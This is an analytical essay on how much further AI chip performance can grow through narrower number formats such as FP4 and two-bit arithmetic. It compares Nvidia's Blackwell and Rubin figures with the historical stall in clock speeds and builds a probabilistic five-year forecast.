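Cutting the range to a quarter divides this error by 16, the same as adding two bits. In Dally's example, the values run from −0.8 to 0.8, but nearly all of them are close to zero. Clipping everything beyond ±0.2 increases the error for the few large values but greatly reduces it for all the others. Dally says the best choice of range makes four bits almost as accurate as six. The other technique gives each small group of values its own scale factor, which is worth about another bit. On a test chip, the circuits for this technique added only 0.8 percent to the energy used.

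The gains from these tricks also come only once. A two-bit format would have only four values and would need the tricks just to limit its loss of accuracy. A one-bit format would have only two values, and if one were zero, all nonzero numbers would have to share the same sign.

### How well four bits work

Accuracy sets an economic limit on how few bits a number format can use, like the limit that stopped voltage scaling. A chip can run two-bit arithmetic, but the model's loss of accuracy may outweigh the gain in speed. Four-bit formats are already close to routine for running finished models. Nvidia reports that its four-bit format, NVFP4, is nearly as accurate as the eight-bit FP8, often to within about 1 percent.

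Training is harder because it makes small corrections over a very long run, and errors can build up. Nvidia's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* describes training a language model with 12 billion weights twice on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The two versions had similar error on held-out text throughout training and scored about the same on tests of different skills. The test compared NVFP4 with FP8, so the title's claim about 16-bit precision relies on earlier studies in which FP8 matched 16-bit training.

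The four-bit run needed several extra techniques. The researchers transformed the matrices to spread out unusually large values before rounding them. They also rounded some numbers up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that 3.2 becomes 3 four times out of five and 4 the rest of the time. The results average 3.2, whereas rounding to the nearest value would give 3 every time, and those errors would add up.

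The AI company Thinking Machines Lab went further with its own model Inkling 2 Small. The company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, published in November 2026, describes how it trained the model on GB300 chips. The company says this is the largest model it knows of that used four-bit arithmetic throughout training in the forward pass, the calculation that produces the model's output. The backward pass, which then works out how to change each weight, typically takes about twice as much arithmetic.

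The company used the four-bit format NVFP4 only for the forward pass in the model's expert layers, whose sets of weights each handle some of the tokens, and kept the backward pass in MXFP8. On the GB300, NVFP4 is three times as fast as MXFP8. Yet compared with training entirely in MXFP8, combining the two formats was 8 percent faster in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. It was 20 percent faster in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores.

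Amdahl's law explains the difference. If part of a job runs three times faster and the whole job runs 8 percent faster, that part took about 11 percent of the original time. For reinforcement learning, the share is 25 percent. These are effective shares, since converting numbers between formats uses some of the time saved. Even if the entire forward pass had run in four bits, a third of the arithmetic would have run three times faster, and the whole job would have run at most 29 percent faster.

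So the move to four bits isn't finished, and it will keep bringing benefits for some time without any new format. Progress has also been slow. Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, more than two and a half years before Thinking Machines published its results.

### How many doublings remain

The easy steps may be over, because only two halvings remain from four bits to one, each saves less than the last, and Nvidia has already used the best-known ways to recover lost accuracy. Its newest GPU design, Rubin, didn't go below four bits. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented its progress as FP8 in 2023, then NVFP4, then "adaptive sparsity" in 2026.

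Dally agrees that the steps are getting harder but expects more of them. When asked in Singapore what would follow FP4, he said that "you can go quite a bit less than four bits", and that he couldn't discuss some of the methods because they would be in upcoming GPUs. When another questioner doubted that the next ten years could match the last ten, Dally said that going from FP32 to FP16 had been really easy and the step after FP4 would be harder, but "there's still room for a bunch of doublings there".

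These quotations come from a CEOInterviews.AI transcript that isn't reliable on every detail. For example, it gives about six petaflops for a 2015 chip, while Dally's slides give 6.84 trillion operations per second, roughly a thousandth of that. The NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) supports the general point, reporting that Dally saw room to go beyond FP4 and quoting him as saying that "cleverness will continue pushing us forward".

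Dally also said that arithmetic coding can reduce storage below one bit per value. If 90 percent of the values in a list are zero and the rest are one, a good code needs only about 0.47 bits per value, because long runs of zeros take few bits to describe. This saves memory traffic, but the chip has to decode the values before it can multiply them, so the multipliers gain little. Logarithmic numbers could simplify the arithmetic without removing any bits, because multiplying two of them takes only an addition. In Dally's four-bit example, their largest error is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for floating point. He said they have had little commercial success because floating point is almost as good.

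It isn't clear whether the "bunch of doublings" would all come from formats, because Dally had just been talking about doubling the performance of each GPU generation by any means. In his 2024 slides, he estimates that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would together bring another tenfold gain in efficiency, or 3.3 doublings. If formats supply one or two of those doublings, Dally and the sceptics don't disagree by much.

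Dally's knowledge of designs that outsiders can't see is a reason to take his estimate seriously. But he works for the company that sells them, and by the test used on the industry roadmap, his estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. There is good published evidence for training in four bits, but so far none comparable for training in two bits.

### Checking the headline figures

The 5,000-fold gain compares a rate in FP32 with a rate in FP4 with sparsity, though the chart's axis is labelled in eight-bit integer operations. Without sparsity, the B200 reaches 10,000 trillion operations per second, and the gain is about 2,500-fold. A better check is to compare chips in the same format. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown 36 percent a year across AI chips from many companies, doubling every 2.3 years.

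Its data also show how much the second die contributes. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 reached about 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second with its matrix circuits, and Blackwell Ultra, the two-die chip in the GB300, reached 2,500 trillion in 2025. Throughput therefore grew about 45 percent a year per GPU, but only 33 percent per die.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) also removes the effect of formats, by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the bit width of the format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide has the same TPP. Epoch AI uses TPP to track how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

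TPP cancels a format's contribution only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. The table shows speeds without sparsity, in petaflops, and the TPP calculated from each.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP at 16, 8 and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | – | 16, 16, – |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 40, 40, 40 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 40, 40, 60 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 64, 140, 140 |

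On the H100 and GB200, TPP is the same whichever format you choose. On the GB300 it is 50 percent higher at four bits, which accounts for the chip's entire gain in TPP over the GB200. Nvidia made both chips in the same process with 208 billion transistors each, and lists the same speed for both in FP8 and the same 20 petaflops in FP4 with sparsity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Nvidia gave up some speed in eight-bit integer and 64-bit arithmetic to get the extra four-bit speed, and the power limit rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts.

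The choice of number format affects the trend in TPP per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives 1.32 times as much TPP per dollar as the GB200. At eight or 16 bits it would give 12 percent less than the GB200, because it costs more and is no faster. The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. If the fit is repeated using the GB300's eight-bit speed, the growth rate falls from 49 percent a year to about 40 percent.

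TPP also includes gains from larger dies, higher power and circuits built for matrices, and it measures peak speed rather than the speed of a real program. Prices add some uncertainty because Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what they cost to procure, but Nvidia's at what customers pay. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Three years of data that include only one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for a five-year forecast.

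Nvidia advertises the GB300 as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, comparing 15 petaflops in FP4 with 2 in FP8. Faster FP8 accounts for a factor of 2.5, the usual gain from halving the bits for another 2, and the extra speed that Blackwell Ultra gives to FP4 for the remaining 1.5. The GB300 also has twice as many dies and twice the power limit, so its FP8 speed per die and per watt is only 1.25 times that of the H100.

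### Rubin as a test

Rubin is the newest evidence, and it is a useful test because its narrowest number format is no narrower than Blackwell's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports a fivefold gain over the GB200 for running models. But that compares Rubin's 50 petaflops, which Nvidia marks as a sparse figure, with the GB200's 10 petaflops without sparsity.

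| Comparison | GB200 | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 10 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 5.0 |
| FP4, both with sparsity | 20 petaflops | 50 petaflops | 2.5 |
| FP4, both without | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 |
| FP8, both without | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 3.5 |
| 16-bit, both without | 2.5 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |

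The 3.5-fold gain came without a change in format, which is evidence against the view that progress depends on narrower formats. The gain averaged 87 percent a year over roughly two years. Nvidia attributes part of it to circuits that process twice as much data per clock cycle.

At 16 bits, however, speed rose only as fast as the number of transistors, about 26 percent a year. Rubin's designers evidently put most of the improvement into the four- and eight-bit formats. FP8 was twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the GB200 and is 4.4 times as fast on Rubin, slightly more than the fourfold saving that the multiplier rule would allow. Shifting a chip's resources towards narrow formats is another one-time gain, and TPP doesn't remove it. Designers can repeat the shift only while much of the chip's hardware is still used for other things.

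Sparsity is also hard to separate from formats. If a chip stores two of every four FP4 numbers and uses two bits to record the position of each, the four take 12 bits, or three bits each, not counting scale factors. A forecast that counts one halving from sparsity and another from narrower formats may be counting some of the same spare precision twice. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia said in a talk that most models can use Rubin's sparsity without changes and that their test scores are close to those without it. The talk also covered faster links between chips, and Rubin has more than twice the memory bandwidth of Blackwell. Both can speed up real programs when higher peak arithmetic speed doesn't.

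### A five-year forecast

Suppose the aim is to forecast the peak speed of Nvidia's best GPU in 2031, relative to Rubin in 2026. The calculation needs a growth rate without new formats and a number of further halvings, each of which doubles the speed:

gain = (1 + annual growth)⁵ × 2^(number of halvings)

| Growth without new formats | No halving | One halving | Two halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%: better manufacturing only | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.4-fold |
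| 23%: process, sparsity and die area | 2.8-fold | 5.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 36%: Epoch AI's 16-bit trend | 4.7-fold | 9.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 52%: all of Dally's factors except formats | 8.1-fold | 16-fold | 32-fold |

If the old growth rate of 2.03-fold a year continued, the total gain would be about 34-fold. Only the estimate in the bottom right corner comes close to that, and it assumes that complex instructions will keep adding 23 percent a year, although they can add at most 12 percent more in total.

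The 36 percent row is the best default because Epoch AI measured that rate in a fixed format on many chips, whereas the other rows depend on rounded factors from one company. The rate is higher than Rubin's growth of 26 percent at 16 bits and well below its 87 percent at four bits. Some sources of that growth, such as the second die, may not last, so a cautious planner could use the 23 percent row instead.

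There is about a 50 percent chance of one more usable halving, from four bits to two, by 2031. The industry has managed three halvings in 12 years, or one every four, and Dally has hinted at something in upcoming products. But Rubin did not halve the width again, no one has shown a large model trained in two bits, and a format that arrived in 2028 might not see much use in training until 2031. A 10 percent chance of two halvings is a generous estimate, because that would mean reaching one-bit arithmetic within five years, faster than the industry has moved so far and with less room for error.

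In the default row, Rubin's 35 petaflops become about 163 at four bits, 326 at two or 651 at one. TPP is roughly 650 in all three cases. Anyone interested in how fast the underlying hardware improves should therefore forecast TPP, while a buyer who can use a narrower format should forecast the speed.

How much a halving helps that buyer depends on the work. Generating text for a single user is mostly limited by how fast the chip can read the model's weights from memory, so one halving can make it up to 1.8 times as fast and two up to three times, counting the scale factors. For training, a rough estimate can be made from the Thinking Machines result, in which the four-bit part took about 4 percent of the time in pretraining and 10 percent in reinforcement learning after the switch to NVFP4. Doubling the speed of that part again would make pretraining about 2 percent faster and reinforcement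 learning about 5 percent faster, unless the company also moved more of the calculation out of eight bits.

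## How far the comparison with clock speed carries

The five-year forecast treats a narrower number format much like a shorter pipeline stage, as a gain that designers can make only once or twice more. But AI chips differ from the processors of 2004. Some differences give them more room to improve than the Pentium 4 had, and others would make a stall harder to recover from.

### Heat and rounding error

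Supply voltage stopped falling because leakage depends on temperature in a way that no ordinary transistor could avoid. Number formats can shrink only until the model can't tolerate any more rounding error, but developers can raise that tolerance by training the model differently.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods for Nvidia's four-bit format on a model with 30 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. Training loss is lower when a model predicts its training text better. With Nvidia's 2025 method, the loss ended about 1.2 percent higher than in 16-bit training, and a combination of newer methods cut the gap to about 0.8 percent.

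The same study may also have found a harder limit. Both of those runs kept the last 15 percent of the model's layers in 16 bits. When the researchers put every layer of an eight-billion-weight model in four bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They suspect that their methods for reducing rounding error can't fix this kind of failure. A year earlier, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) had listed cutting the number of high-precision layers as future work.

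The gap between four-bit and 16-bit training can be smaller in bigger runs. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's researchers copied a model at three points during four-bit training, switched each copy to 16 bits and trained it on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4 percent lower than the four-bit model's. Switching late therefore gained little, but a model trained in 16 bits from the start might have had an even lower loss.

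Below four bits, the best width may depend on which resource is scarce. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that with a fixed amount of memory, it is better to store more weights at the lowest precision that still trains stably than fewer weights at higher precision. This supports storing weights in fewer bits, but does not necessarily mean that arithmetic gets faster. Forecasters have to keep measuring the limit for number formats, whereas they could calculate the leakage limit from the temperature and two physical constants.

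### Which programs gain

A faster clock sped up almost every unmodified program, whereas a narrower number format speeds up only matrix arithmetic that tolerates rounding, and AI models tolerate rounding better on some tasks than on others. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Nvidia, 2026) compares 16-bit and four-bit versions of a finished model on 13 measures. The four-bit version scored only 0.15 percentage points lower on average. It did equally well at fixing bugs in real software (52.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified), but on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, its score fell from 24.4 to 22.1 percent. Some scores rose, so part of the variation is probably chance.

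This difference matters less than it seems for a forecast about AI, because most of the arithmetic in AI is matrix multiplication, but it does affect the timing. When clock speeds stalled, old programs lost their main source of extra speed with the next computer their owners bought. If number formats stop at four bits, users will keep gaining speed for a while after chipmakers can no longer get more from smaller formats, because the move to four-bit training is still under way.

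### Counting the steps

The end of the gains from smaller number formats should be easier to predict than the end of rising clock speeds was. Only two halvings remain between four bits and one, whereas nobody could tell from a chart of clock speeds how many doublings were left.

But some of the clock-speed gains could be counted too. Agarwal and colleagues' count of FO4 delays gave a reasonable date for the end of the pipeline gains, but it did not show that power would stop the rest of the growth at about the same time. Counting bits likewise gives an upper limit on the gain from smaller number formats, but memory bandwidth or power could limit chip performance before designers use the last two halvings.

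### What could take over

In 2004, desktop processors had barely begun to use parallelism, so chipmakers had a large unused source of performance. AI chips already depend on parallelism. If narrower number formats stop helping, adding parallel units can't be a new source of growth as it was for CPUs, because it already contributes to the trend.

This difference should worry a forecaster most, but the replacement for rising clock speeds looked less obvious in 2004 than it does in hindsight. insideHPC's *Patterson* (2010) quotes the computer architect David Patterson comparing the switch to multiple cores to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The industry had made the switch without a clear idea of how people would program the chips. Patterson listed 11 defunct companies that had bet on parallel computers, including Convex, MasPar and Kendall Square Research. Yet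 *A few bad ideas on the way to the triumph*, a retrospective from about 2013, called parallel computing an enormous success "despite many arguments against it". A replacement for narrower formats might look just as unpromising today.

One candidate is to use existing chips better. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports that leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and that running finished models often achieves less than 10 percent. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in the optimistic view, but the headroom is real, though limited. Going from 20 percent to 100 would be a fivefold gain, and a more plausible rise to 40 percent would be a twofold gain. Better utilisation is therefore another one-time gain, about as large as the gain from halving the number of bits used for each value once or twice.

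### Public and private roadmaps

The ITRS published its voltages, leakage and power limits, so outsiders could find the contradictions in its clock forecast. Today each vendor publishes its own plans and chooses what to include. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Nvidia called its roadmap "intact" but did not address rumours that a planned server rack had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

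The ITRS was public but still inaccurate, and suppliers across the industry planned around the same wrong forecasts. Vendors that plan separately can at least make different mistakes. Their roadmaps also cover a few years instead of fifteen, so their claims can be checked against real chips sooner. The loss of a public roadmap matters most for long-range forecasts, because nobody now publishes the detailed assumptions an outsider would need to check a forecast of AI chip performance in 2035.

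### How much time a one-time gain buys

The clock-speed stall is a single case, but chipmakers had met a power limit twenty years earlier. The power used by nMOS chips grew with the number of gates, from about one watt to more than ten. Horowitz and colleagues call this the first power crisis. Chipmakers solved it by switching to CMOS, invented in 1963. A CMOS gate's peak current was as large as an nMOS gate's, but it flowed for only about a twentieth of each clock cycle, which made a tenfold power saving possible.

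The four generations that chipmakers then spent at 5 volts ran from the 2-micrometre process of the early 1980s to the 0.5-micrometre process of the mid-1990s. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer:

generations bought = ln(saving) / ln(growth in power per generation)

If the voltage is fixed and the clock rises in step with transistor speed, power density grows 1.96-fold per generation. A tenfold saving in power therefore lasts ln 10/ln 1.96, or 3.4 generations. The close match is partly luck, because real clocks rose faster than that and chips also grew hotter. But the calculation shows why even a tenfold saving did not last long. The saving from CMOS would have had to be a hundredfold to last twice as long.

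The same method works for number formats if the aim is to maintain an old growth rate. Nvidia's peak speed grew 2.03-fold a year from 2012 to 2024, and the default forecast without new formats is 1.36-fold a year. New formats would have to provide the remaining factor of 1.49 a year (2.03/1.36).

| Gain | Size | What it has to offset | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| nMOS to CMOS | 10-fold | 1.96-fold per generation | 3.4 generations |
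| Supply from 5 to 1.3 volts | 15-fold | 1.96-fold per generation | 4.0 generations |
| Four bits to two | 2-fold | 1.49-fold per year | 1.7 years |
| Four bits to one | 4-fold | 1.49-fold per year | 3.5 years |

The second row covers the generations from 0.5 micrometres to 130 nanometres, when voltage fell in step with transistor size. Its result follows directly from Dennard's rules. The saving was similar in size to the one from CMOS, but it ran out sooner as the industry sped up. These four generations passed in about seven years, whereas the four that CMOS had made possible took more than ten.

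The switch to CMOS ended better than the stall of 2004 because engineers had other gains in reserve. They had known about CMOS for nearly two decades before they needed it, and they left the voltage at 5 volts while they relied on it, so they could start lowering the voltage when the saving from CMOS ran out. In 2005, however, Horowitz and colleagues wrote that many of the "magic bullets" for saving energy without losing speed "have already been found and exploited". To judge what happens after a one-time gain, a forecaster should therefore list the gains that the industry knows about but has not yet used.

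### Whether a need for doublings produces them

A list of known gains always looks short, because nobody can list inventions that haven't happened yet. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives a reason to expect more of them. As developers use more computing power for training, a model's loss falls towards a minimum, but ever more slowly:

loss above the minimum ∝ (computing power)^(−0.063)

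Cutting the remaining loss by 10 percent therefore takes 5.3 times as much computation and, without better efficiency, 5.3 times as much energy. In Lu's model, a developer who uses the same amount of energy every year cuts the remaining loss by 25 percent over ten years if efficiency doubles every two years, but by only 14 percent if efficiency never improves.

Lu argues that this pressure makes the whole field organise around finding more efficiency, much as Moore's law worked as a "coordination device" for chipmakers. The gains can come from chips, number formats, model designs or the software that runs the models, so progress in one area can make up for a stall in another. Lu claims that AI scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency to continue, but not that these doublings are guaranteed.

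The clock-speed record supports part of this argument. An organised search produced high-k insulators close to the roadmap's date. Designers also found large power savings before 2004 and turned to multiple cores afterwards. People who expected computing as a whole to stop improving were wrong.

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) helped coordinate the industry by giving suppliers shared targets to plan around, yet clock speeds still stopped rising. The search for other ways to speed up programs did not fully make up for the loss, since even perfectly parallel programs never regained the pace of improvement seen before 2003. Owners of serial programs needed more speed as much as anyone, but their need was not enough to produce it.

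AI developers would face a similar task if formats stopped improving. To maintain Nvidia's old rate of improvement, the other sources of peak speed would have to grow about twice as fast as before, even though the largest of them is nearly used up. Software and model design could fill some of the gap, but how fast they improve depends on the measure. Lu cites a doubling every 16 months in the efficiency of image-recognition training, and a 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of running a language model at a given test score, which is equivalent to a halving about every three months. Lu accepts that AI has no agreed pace of improvement, and Lu's earlier *The Race to Efficiency* (2025) concedes that limits like those on transistors may eventually require "new paradigms".

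Lu's argument is reasonable evidence that the cost of a given AI capability will keep falling. It is much weaker evidence that gains from any particular source, such as number formats, will continue.

### Calling the end too early

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of running models in low-precision number formats, has already said that a 2024 study clearly showed the field had reached the limits of such methods, and he saw a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. In that study, *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits and fitted a formula for how precision affects loss. According to The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision*, they calculated that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of computing power, and that training in 4 bits would require disproportionately larger models.

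The 2024 study's largest models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. Within a year, Nvidia had trained a model in four bits on 10 trillion tokens. The formula described how models behaved with the training methods the study tested, and better methods changed the relationship. Extrapolating from small models can't rule out such a change, just as measuring leakage through silicon dioxide could not rule out a different insulator.

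Small tests can also overstate how well a method works. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their four-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Results from a short run, good or bad, are weak evidence about training at full scale.

In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes leaving the field in August 2024 because its returns were diminishing. In December 2025, Dettmers argued more broadly that GPUs had reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Dettmers considered every improvement since then, including narrower formats, matrix circuits and faster memory, a one-off feature that "exhausts quickly", and claimed that the last significant generation had already arrived.

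Dettmers's list of one-off features is largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. CMOS and the fall in voltage were also one-off gains, yet together they supported about twenty years of growth. A forecaster also has to estimate how often new one-off gains appear. Weeks after Dettmers wrote, Nvidia launched Rubin, which brought a large gain without a narrower number format, although its modest gain at 16 bits is closer to what Dettmers would have expected.

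Forecasts built from a list of sources of hardware gains tend to be too low, because they omit any source missing from the list. Epoch AI's model predicts that GPUs will reach a final speed of between 100 and 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, with a median date of 2033 for the last of its limits. The model excludes matrix circuits, but Blackwell Ultra already uses them to perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The forecast may still prove right about ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but an AI developer who used it to plan would have badly underestimated the speed available.

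### Weighing the two errors

Predicting the end of growth too early can be as wrong as predicting it too late. Someone who predicted in November 1995 that clock speeds would stay at 200 megahertz would have been too low by a factor of 15 seven years later. Anyone who then expected that growth to repeat over the next seven years would have predicted 47 gigahertz for late 2009, about 14 times too high.

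The costs of the two errors depend on who is making the decision. Let E be the cost of preparing for an end that doesn't come, and L the cost of being unprepared for one that does. If p is the probability that the gain ends within the planning period, preparing is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × E, or p > E / (E + L)

Suppose that in 2003 a software company was deciding whether to rewrite its program for several cores. An unnecessary rewrite would waste $1 million, while failing to rewrite before clock speeds stalled would cost $4 million more than rewriting in time. The company should start the rewrite if the chance of a stall is above 20 percent. For a supplier of chipmaking equipment, the two losses might be reversed, in which case it should wait until the chance is above 80 percent. If both believe the chance is 50 percent, the software company should act and the supplier should wait.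 A probability is therefore more useful to them than a forecast that says only that the trend will or won't continue, which would lead one of them to the wrong decision.

How much evidence a company can wait for also depends on how long it needs to change course. Intel moved its engineers to dual-core chips within a year, so it could wait for clear evidence. Software companies needed much longer and had to act on weaker signs. The same applies to a two-bit format, which has a roughly even chance of arriving by 2031. An AI developer who rents chips by the month loses little by waiting. A company designing a data centre that will make money only if chips get another doubling from two-bit arithmetic would be risking the whole project on roughly even odds, and should have a plan that works at four bits.
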